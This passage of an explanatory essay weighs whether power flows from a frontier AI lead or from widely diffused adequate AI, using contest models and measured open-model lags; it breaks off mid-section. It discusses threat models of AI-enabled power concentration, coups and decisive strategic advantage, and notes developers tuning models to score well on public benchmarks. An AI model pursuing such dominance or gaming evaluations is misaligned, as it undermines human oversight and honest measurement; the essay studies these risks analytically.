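# Frontier Leads and Widely Available AI as Sources of Power

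## The question and the two arguments

Artificial intelligence (AI) is shifting power among companies, governments and smaller groups, and people who study this disagree about where the power comes from. Some think it comes from having better AI than everyone else. Others think it comes from having AI that is good enough for the job, which many actors can have at once.

Suppose one firm has trained a model that nobody else can match, and keeps it for itself and a few partners. In the same month a thousand other groups, among them start-ups, ministries and criminal gangs, are running a model about as good as last year's best. Who has gained power? Both halves of the picture had real counterparts in 2026. The AI company Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, privileged access to its Mythos model for defensive security work, as *How should we update on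 AI enabled coups post Mythos* (2026) recounts. In July the Chinese company Moonshot put its large model Kimi K3 online for anyone to download, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

The firm in the example can do things that the thousand groups cannot, but the groups now have abilities that hardly anyone had a year earlier, and some of those may be what they need to block the firm. Taking the question further requires some definitions.

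### Power, leads and adequacy

Power here means the ability to get outcomes against the resistance of others, or to stop others from getting theirs. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use a similar definition, which they take from the sociologist Max Weber. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, define power more broadly, as the ability to modify one's environment. A farmer who buys a better tractor gains power in the broad sense even if every neighbour buys the same one, but in Weber's sense the neighbours' tractors cancel much of the gain. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Extreme power concentration*, calls the broad sense "power-to" and Weber's sense "power-over". Its author thinks the two differ mainly in economics, because ideological, military and political contests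 are closer to zero-sum.

The frontier is the most capable AI in existence at a given time. It keeps advancing, so a frontier model is ordinary a year later. The public can't see all of it, because companies already deploy some models without releasing them, as Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

An actor's *relative advantage*, or frontier lead, is how much better its AI is than its rivals' AI. Its *absolute capability* is what its AI can do, regardless of what others have. *Adequate capability* is absolute capability above the level a task needs, beyond which improvement adds little. Adequacy depends on the task, so a model may be an adequate substitute for a frontier model in finding software flaws, to use one of Commey's examples, but not in breaking into a network unaided.

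Relative advantage and absolute capability can move in opposite directions, as a calculation from Commey's model shows. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute through theft, copying or a rival's release. Each group's chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 a year for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, the attackers have a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year and the defenders a 50% chance, a gap of 11 points. If the developer instead releases the model to everyone at the start, and both groups can use it immediately and equally well, the gap disappears, but the total expected capability in circulation after a year is about four fifths higher than if the model had been withheld. Commey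 calls the gap a "capability moat" and the total "aggregate capability". The rates are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but release can close the gap and raise the total whatever their values.

### How developers make and run models

Most of the debate concerns general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a very large network of numbers, called weights or parameters, which set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. During *training*, developers feed the network huge quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens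 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

*Inference* is the use of a model after training, such as to write a travel plan someone asks for. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies usually charge for access by the token. Large jobs use many tokens. Commey cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a single run against a simulated computer network used 100 million.

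*Compute* means computing power, and people use the word for both the calculations and the chips that perform them. Training takes an enormous amount of compute in one stretch. Inference takes a little for each token, and the total grows with the number of users, the number of copies of the model and the time the model spends on each problem. Time per problem has become important because many recent models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which improves the answers but uses more compute.

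Who can use a model depends heavily on what its developer does with the weights. The developer of a *closed-weight* model keeps them private, and customers reach the model through a website or a programming interface, where the developer can monitor use, refuse requests or cut off access. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, run them and modify them, including to remove safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

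Many people who are free to download Kimi K3's open weights can't run the model, because Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips. Closing a model's weights doesn't fully protect its capability either. Other developers can copy part of it without seeing the weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

### The lead argument

The case for the firm with the unmatched model has four premises:

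1. Some actor's AI is ahead of everyone else's.
2. The lead lasts long enough for its holder to use it.
3. The holder can convert the lead into power.
4. Followers with adequate AI cannot neutralise what the leader does.

If all four are true, the actor with the best AI gains power over the rest. The argument needs all four, because a lead gives no power if it vanishes before anyone can act on it, or if it is in a skill that rivals can easily counter.

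*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the most far-reaching version, which it calls the dominance doctrine. It begins with AI systems taking over most AI research. The quality of the best available AI then sets the pace of progress, so the leader also improves fastest and a small gap widens instead of closing. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences, including coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. The process ends in a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. In this version, the lead lasts because AI research is automated, and the resulting weapons prevent followers from countering it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori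 and colleagues quote at length, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Another version of the argument relies on AI labour rather than new superweapons. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. Hadshar argues that a small group with enough AI workers could act without persuading them. Groups with the best AI systems would gain more power than others because they would have the most capable workforce.

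The people who lean this way mostly expect AI to speed up its own development soon. They include researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that companies or countries at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. Others, such as Aschenbrenner, want their own side to win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI companies in democracies must have better models than China's for the democracies to prevail. Forethought's researchers share much of the forecast but treat it mainly as a danger.

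### The diffusion argument

The case for the thousand groups also has four premises:

1. Capability spreads quickly from the frontier to many actors.
2. Adequate AI suffices for most sources of power.
3. Skills, institutions and hardware matter more than the model.
4. Many capable hands check one another.

If these claims are true, a lead in models does not stay valuable for long, and power goes to whoever makes the best use of widely available AI.

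*Diffusion* here means both the spread of a capability to many actors and its adoption in ordinary use. Access spreads much faster than adoption. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. They cite the precedent of electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings, production lines and the way their employees worked.

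The claims that access is fast and adoption is slow reinforce each other. If everyone can get a good model within months but needs decades to learn to use it well, differences in learning will matter far more than a head start of a few months. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies this reasoning to countries. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) argues that diffusion matters more than invention in the technological rivalry between the United States and China. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, excerpted on a blog as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding spoke of a "diffusion marathon".

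The premise about adequate AI rests on the idea that performance on many tasks has an upper limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance limits what anyone can achieve in such areas and that humans already perform close to that limit, which would leave a better model little room to improve.

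The diffusion argument's premise is that skills, institutions and hardware matter more than having the best model, which still allows for other kinds of inequality. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). If hardware matters more than models, the thousand groups may all depend on a few owners of data centres.

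The argument about checks is that when many people have a tool, those who want to resist its abuse have it too. Kapoor and Narayanan return to this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Programs that find software flaws automatically, at a scale no human could match, have been free to download for years. Defenders also had them and could examine their own systems more deeply than outsiders could, so the programs became core tools of defence. *All Watched Over* (2026) makes a political version of the argument, by analogy with the checks and balances of the US constitution.

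### How both can be right

Experts are divided as well. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, ran between April and June 2026. Of those who answered, 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier models in 2035, and 54% expected dozens. Only 10% placed themselves near the middle of the scale. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The respondents were mostly North American, and the question covered only who will be able to build frontier AI, not who will gain power from it. Still, the two clusters suggest that respondents understand the technology in different ways, and a compromise between their views may not match reality.

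But the two arguments are more compatible than the disagreement between their supporters suggests. "Long enough to use" and "quickly" can both describe the same six months. Half a year is far too short for a country to reorganise its industry around a new model, but it may be ample for a criminal group that wants to break into a hospital's computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

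The two camps also focus on different kinds of power. Ding's work is mostly about economic power and long-run productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, while the dominance doctrine is mainly about weapons. Adequate AI could therefore be enough for a country to prosper but not to deter an enemy.

The balance could also shift. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal notes that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. That hope may be reasonable as long as people do most of the work of improving AI. But Segal thinks the followers might never catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly and frontier models still need huge amounts of energy, chips and capital.

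Both arguments can apply to one country at the same time. Most states rent frontier AI from American companies. The export restrictions that the US government imposed on Anthropic's models in 2026 took effect within days, faster than any government could have bought a replacement. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that a state cut off in this way loses frontier AI for its own defence but still faces attackers, who keep near-frontier capability whatever the restrictions.

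Power could also concentrate without a frontier leader, a possibility that neither argument fully covers. The LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration* argues that automation by itself moves income and bargaining power from workers to the much smaller group of people who own capital, however many AI companies compete.

### Whether concentrated power would be bad

People who agree on what confers power often disagree on who should have it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging Western efforts to build human-level AI into a single project. Its tentative best guess is that this would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* gives just as much weight to the powers of superintelligence but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if such systems can devise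 cheap weapons against which no defence works, every additional actor with such a system endangers everyone else, and the only safe course is to stop those actors from ever getting one.

Supporters of wide availability also have to make a value judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it because they worry most about people using AI for their own ends, from terrorism to ordinary exploitation, and because they think a society that relies on a few gatekeepers is badly harmed when one of them fails. They accept that the same policy could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, if one ever existed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion as automatically safe, and says the outcome depends on accountability and institutional limits. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration is similarly cautious, with three conditions: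 AI must enable a person or group to acquire power, they must use it to disempower most other people, and the result must become hard to reverse. A frontier lead bears most directly on the first condition.

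## Contests decided by rank and tasks decided by a threshold

The value of a better AI model depends on what it is used for. Two companies that use AI to write bids for the same contract are in a *contest*, because only one can win and each company's result depends on the other's model. Translating a company's manuals is a *threshold task*, because customers need to be able to follow the translations, but the company gains little by translating better than its rivals. A frontier lead is worth most in contests where small differences decide the result.

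### How an edge becomes a win

Economists describe contests with a *contest success function*, a formula that converts what each side puts in into its chance of winning. The standard version goes back to Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2001). Rent-seeking means spending money to win favours from a government instead of producing something. In Tullock's game, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) describe it in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, two people bid for a political favour. The higher bidder has the better chance but no guarantee, since the politician may have other considerations. If actor 1 puts in x and actor 2 puts in y, actor 1 wins with probability

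x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive small differences in input are. At m = 1, a side with 55% of the total input has a 55% chance of winning, as in a raffle. Near m = 0, each side has about a 50% chance whatever the two sides put in. As m approaches infinity, the side with the larger input becomes certain to win, as in Lanchester's equations of combat.

Suppose x and y are the quality of actor 1's and actor 2's AI, and actor 1's is 20% better. Then x/y is 1.2, and actor 1's chance of winning is 1.2^m / (1.2^m + 1).

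| m | 1.2^m | Chance that the better side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 86% |
| 30 | 237 | 99.6% |

The same lead can give a side barely better than even odds in one contest and near-certain victory in another. Luck accounts for much of the difference. *Contest Functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, derives the formula by multiplying each side's input by a random factor and having the side with the better performance win. The more widely the random factor varies, the lower m is and the less a better model helps.

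Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of the two inputs. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between them, in which actor 1 wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))) and k has the same role as m. Under this formula, a side that puts in nothing still gets something, whereas under Tullock's it loses everything, however little its opponent puts in. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and one side values the prize at 400 while the other values it at 100. The first side puts in about 66, and the second puts in nothing but still ends with 6.7% of the prize.

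Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit battles on an open field, where both sides are well informed and weapons keep working. The difference form fits better when losers have refuges, information is poor and winners get tired. An actor with much weaker AI may have refuges too, such as customers on long contracts or a legal system that protects its property.

The two forms also predict different results when everybody's AI improves. If inputs of 120 and 100 both become ten times larger, the leader's chance of winning stays the same in the ratio form, because 1,200 is still 20% more than 1,000. In the difference form with k = 0.04, the leader's chance rises from 69% to over 99.9%, because the gap has grown from 20 to 200.

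Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both the ratio form and the difference form from axioms. The key axiom is that the contest between any two parties does not depend on what a third party puts in. The ratio form follows if the odds must also stay the same when everyone's input is multiplied by the same number, and the difference form follows if they must stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's input. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of formulas that mix the two requirements.

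It isn't obvious which form suits AI, partly because AI quality has no natural unit. Jia and colleagues point out that taking logarithms turns one form into the other. If a benchmark score rises by one point each time the underlying ability doubles, then a fixed ratio in ability is a fixed difference in points. Calling one system "20% better" than another therefore means little without specifying the scale.

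### Tasks with a threshold

In a threshold task, the payoff is zero below some level T and almost constant above it. If T is 100, a model at 99 is useless and models at 100 and 120 are about equally useful. Real thresholds are usually more gradual, since a translation with a few mistakes is still worth something. Most importantly, the payoff does not depend on y. Whatever models others have, an actor slightly below T would gain a great deal from a 20% better model, while an actor above T would gain almost nothing.

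When m is very large, a contest resembles a threshold task because the chance of winning jumps from almost zero to almost one. But the jump comes at the rival's level, so an actor with a model at 120 beats a rival at 100 and then loses when the rival reaches 125. With a fixed threshold, an actor can stop improving once it has passed.

Extra capability brings a leader diminishing returns in a contest, as long as the rival stands still. At m = 10, doubling the edge from 20% to 40% raises the chance of winning only from 86% to 97%. Followers often have more to gain. Hirshleifer calculates where an extra unit of input adds most to the chance of winning, and in the ratio form that point is always below the rival's level. At m = 3, it is 79% of the rival's level. A follower there gains more from a small improvement than the leader does, which helps explain why followers may try so hard to catch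 up.

### Positional goods and superstar markets

Some prizes stay limited in number however much everyone improves. The economist Fred Hirsch called them *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined the term clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, uses the book to reconstruct a definition of them as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, suburban land and leadership jobs. Who gets them depends on rank in something else, usually money or qualifications.

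A positional good is a kind of prize, and a contest is a way of deciding who gets a prize. As Tyssedal notes, if three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three best-qualified applicants. Rank therefore matters, but the third-best applicant does as well as the best. The supply of a positional good may also grow slightly, so Tyssedal considers competition for it only roughly zero-sum.

Hirsch also described how such competition becomes wasteful. As more people gain the qualifications for leadership jobs, employers screen harder, and applicants need more education for the same jobs. Widely available AI could have the same effect on job applications. Once every applicant can produce a polished application, polish no longer helps anyone stand out, but an applicant without it may not get an interview.

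The economist Sherwin Rosen proposed a related theory in 1981 to explain why a few superstars earn most of the money in some fields. According to *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri 2012), the theory applies where customers see a lesser performer as an imperfect substitute for a better one and serving one more customer costs little. A small difference in quality can then produce a large difference in earnings. The theory only partly fits AI companies. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but every answer takes compute, so the company with the best model may not have enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use it.

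Economists disagree about how closely success follows quality, even in the arts. Perri finds that superstar effects can arise without the conditions Rosen described, and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, reports no agreement on how talent relates to success.

A superstar market differs from a contest because total earnings can grow and one company can succeed without defeating another. A customer who pays for the best model may also pay for the second best. High earnings give an AI company power over others only if it can use the money, or its customers' dependence on it, to get its way.

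### Four hard cases

A country with a small nuclear arsenal seems to face a threshold task, but the threshold depends on the attacker's forces. Britain and France each have a few hundred warheads while Russia has thousands, and they rely on the idea that being able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is enough to deter it. For that threat to work, enough warheads have to survive a first strike and then get through the attacker's defences.

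Suppose a country has 100 warheads and needs ten to reach their targets to deter an attack. If half survive a first strike and 80% of those get through, 40 arrive. Now suppose its enemy uses better AI to find submarines and mobile launchers and to guide interceptors. If only 10% of the warheads survive and half of those get through, only five arrive, and the deterrent fails even though the arsenal is the same size. A minimal deterrent can therefore hold against an enemy with far more warheads but fail against one with better surveillance and defences, which supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to provide.

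High-speed trading looks like the opposite case. When a share is briefly cheaper on one exchange than on another, the first trader to act takes the profit and a trader who is a tiny fraction of a second later gets nothing, so m is close to infinite for speed. A large language model is too slow to make each of these trades, so a firm would more plausibly use it beforehand, to write faster code or search for patterns. A lead in AI helps only if it improves whatever decides the contest, which here is speed, so a rival with a worse model and a faster connection could still get there first.

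Steep contests can also be expensive to enter. Baye and colleagues show that for values of m up to 2, two equal contestants each spend m/4 of the prize's value trying to win it. Together they spend half of the prize's value at m = 1 and all of it at m = 2. When m is infinite, they spend all of it on average. In experiments that Baye and colleagues discuss, players competing for eight dollars spent 56% of the prize at m = 1 and 84% at m = 3. Evenly matched traders may therefore make little profit, and most of the benefit may go to a firm with an edge that the others can't buy.

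A courtroom with AI on both sides combines features of contests and thresholds. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Skaperdas and Vaidya in which a judge weighs the evidence from a plaintiff and a defendant, and the side with the truth behind it gets stronger evidence for the same effort. Suppose that the judge starts out undecided and that equal effort produces evidence in a ratio of seven to three in the plaintiff's favour. The judge then puts the chance that the plaintiff is right at 70%. Different distributions of AI have quite different effects:

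- If AI makes both sides' evidence ten times stronger, the figure stays at 70%.
- If only the defendant has AI, and it doubles the strength of the defendant's evidence, the figure falls to 54%.
- If both have AI but the defendant's makes evidence 20% stronger than the plaintiff's does, it falls to 66%.

Having no AI hurts the plaintiff much more than having the second-best AI. But judges usually have to give a verdict, not a probability. If the judge rules for whichever side is more likely to be right, lowering the plaintiff's probability of being right from 70% to 66% doesn't change the verdict. In a closer case, where that probability would be 52% with equal AI, the same 20% edge lowers it to 47% and reverses the verdict. How much a lead in AI matters therefore depends on the decision rule and on how close the case already was.

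Giving every contestant the same AI can also change how they rank. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models contests such as promotions and grant competitions, in which better AI makes routine effort that requires no private expertise more productive for everyone. Contestants who used to win through expertise could therefore lose their advantage.

In the remaining case, the threshold rises because rivals improve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines a defender's threshold as the ratio of how fast the defender can prevent failures to how fast growing capability opens new ways to cause a catastrophe. For example, a bank that can close 100 security holes a month keeps up while attackers' AI opens 80 a month. If the attackers get a better model and open 120, the bank's backlog grows by 20 a month, even though its defences are as good as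 before.

Whether AI is adequate can therefore depend on what opponents have. The bank still doesn't need the best AI, because it only has to match the attackers it faces. If they use models a year behind the frontier, a bank that is six months behind may be safe, other things being equal. But it has to keep upgrading, or it would eventually fall below the threshold. In such cases, the diffusion argument's claim that adequate AI is enough holds only for actors who can keep getting newer models.

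### What the formula leaves out

One objection is that model quality is only part of what each side puts into a contest. Jia and colleagues note that the "effort" in a war is military capacity, which comes from many kinds of labour and equipment. Suppose each side's input is the quality of its model multiplied by the number of copies it runs. If the leader's model is 20% better but the rival can run 50% more copies, the leader's input is 1.2 and the rival's is 1.5. At m = 10 the leader then wins only about 10% of the time. A steep contest favours the side with the larger input, which may be the one with more chips. However, multiplying quality by copies is an assumption, and in some tasks no number of weaker copies can do what one stronger model does.

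A second problem is that researchers rarely measure m. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers usually can't observe effort, so they rely on substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties. The state of a contest also affects how hard people try. In a study of professional basketball, Jia excluded games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then tend to rest their best players. Even with good data, the competing formulas are hard to tell apart. One comparison using results from the 1986 baseball season found little difference between two of them.

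Work on AI often has to assume a value for m. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models the cyber risk of deploying AI, sets it to 1 in its baseline. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The steepness of their contest depends on an assumed level of technological uncertainty. Doubling that level blurs the boundaries between racing and pausing, and makes pausing rational in more situations. A guess about steepness can therefore change the advice governments draw from a model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any single step in AI capability would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

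A low m can also understate the value of an edge, because small advantages add up over repeated rounds. An actor with a 20% edge at m = 1 wins 55% of single rounds, but has about an 82% chance of winning the majority of 101 rounds and a 99.8% chance over 1,001. These figures assume that luck is independent from round to round and that the rival never catches up. A firm that makes thousands of small trades can come close to these conditions, unlike a country that fights one war.

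Small differences can accumulate within a single task too. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Two models that seem equally adequate on short tasks may therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold for a long one.

### Questions to ask about any domain

Whether a frontier lead gives power in a particular domain depends on how steeply the payoff rises with capability, whether the payoff has a ceiling and whether the opponent adapts. Past results give some idea of the steepness if they show how often slightly better competitors won and over how many rounds. The best evidence of a ceiling comes from comparing newer and older models on the real task, at its full length. If the newer model does no better, a lead in general capability is probably worth little there, at least for now.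 That is more likely to stay true of reading X-rays, which don't change to fool the software, than of detecting fraud, because fraudsters study a bank's filters and try again.

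## The size and duration of the frontier lead

The lead argument requires somebody to be ahead long enough to use the advantage. In the first half of 2026, the best models anyone could download were roughly half a year behind the best ones companies sold. The true lead was probably longer, because companies do not release everything they build.

### Why followers advance without catching up

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of software that recognises objects in photographs. Training it to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because a dollar bought more computation and better algorithms needed less of it.

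When training gets cheaper, more actors can afford to reach any fixed level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. Each actor can also reach a higher level on the same budget, which they call the *performance effect*. If costs fall tenfold, a start-up with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $100 million, but a company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $10 billion. The company therefore stays ahead even as capabilities spread, and it is the first to discover any new abilities that appear at the higher level.

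This simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that actors use only models they have trained themselves. But as Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in the longer 2023 version of their paper, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some improvements secret. Both widen the gap. Releasing a model's weights narrows it, because followers can then use the model without paying to train it.

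The performance effect weakens on tasks that have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending improves them very little and followers can catch up.

### The pace of algorithmic progress

Access spreads faster with more *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements that let developers reach the same performance with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 3,600 chips today would need 100 in two years, even if chips did not improve. The estimate is very uncertain. An alternative calculation in the paper's appendix gave anything from twofold to 400-fold, though the paper calls that calculation unreliable.

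Researchers also disagree about how much of the frontier's advance comes from algorithms. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied. Shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of only 7.5. The paper also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability.

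If progress comes mainly from computation, the richest developers should stay ahead. If it comes from methods that everyone learns, followers can keep up cheaply. Secret methods could keep a developer ahead even of a richer rival. Even shared methods may not help everyone equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important advances save more computation the larger the training run is, so they have helped large developers most. One of these advances was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

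### How researchers measure the lag

The research group Epoch AI compares models on a scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Single tests are a poor basis for comparison because they soon become too easy, and few models have taken all the same ones. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, fit one equation to many test results at once:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. On Epoch AI's version of the scale, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has a capability of 150.

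Epoch AI has used the index to estimate several lags:

| Comparison | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| Open-weight models and the frontier | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Chinese and US models | From 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The 8-point gap and the four-month lead seem inconsistent. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap should take about seven months to close.

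Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open-weight model has caught up. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as level with an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it can count as level while its score is still a few points lower. The 8 points are just the average difference between the best open-weight score and the best overall score.

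Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, about 2 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. A deficit that small may well pass the 5% test. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The remaining month could easily arise because the frontier moves in jumps rather than exactly following its long-run trend. Six or seven months is the better estimate of how far behind followers are, since a model that is not significantly worse may still be worse.

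The figure for China comes from yet another test, in which Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The difference between seven months and four therefore doesn't show that Chinese models trail other open-weight models. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight anyway. The rise from three months to four isn't clear evidence of a widening gap either, because the later period covers less than five months.

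Narrower comparisons from later in 2026 give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Models that lag by half a year can thus be good enough for a lot of commercial work.

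Several companies share this lead. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of one another, or roughly four months of progress. OpenAI's lead over its closest competitor was under 3 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

### What the measurements miss

The index covers only models with enough public test results. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If a company uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, the company has had a year's lead. Rivals may have unreleased models too, so even the leader can't be sure how far ahead it is. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI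 published measurements of its internal training progress in November 2026, its chief scientist acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

Developers can also tune their models to do well on public tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. This would make the measured lag too short. According to the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, luck biases the measured lag upward. The first model to pass a given score has often been lucky, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because testers usually run more of them.

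The same post distinguishes two ways to measure the lead. The backward-looking measure is the age of the frontier model that today's best open model matches, and the forward-looking measure is how long open models will take to match today's frontier. Epoch AI's figures are backward-looking. A company deciding how to use its lead needs the forward-looking measure, which nobody knows until open models catch up.

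The lead looks larger when measured by the length of tasks a model can complete. Ho and colleagues found that this length, defined as the time the tasks take a person, rises exponentially with the model's capability score. On their figures, the frontier's task length grows about 7.6-fold a year, so a follower seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's. If the follower's limit is 2 hours, the leader's is about 6.5 hours. A year later, the limits would be roughly 15 and 50 hours. The lag would still be seven months, but the leader could then take on a week's work that the follower could not.

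### How followers catch up

Followers need less time and money than leaders partly because they know what is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish its method. By the forum post's measure, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it in 4.3 months with R1. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of how it had trained the model, which other developers could use as a starting point.

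Knowledge also spreads when employees leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI at the frontier. People who change jobs may know which expensive experiments failed, information that companies rarely publish. Still, the large differences in efficiency between developers suggest that much knowledge stays inside companies, and *Is there "Secret Sauce"* concludes that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

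The most controversial route is distillation from a stronger model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1's underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, though some were on web pages in its training data. Similar answers alone don't prove deliberate distillation, because the web is full of chatbot text. It is unclear how much of the followers' progress depends on distillation, since they have capable researchers and methods of their own.

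Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so competitors can't use it to copy a model that its developer keeps entirely private. A company that withholds its best model gives up sales but also denies competitors one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

### Whether the lead will shrink by itself

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that leaders will eventually have little advantage however fast their spending grows. The argument, which Gundlach and colleagues presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, concerns *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls as computation increases, but with diminishing returns:

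L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

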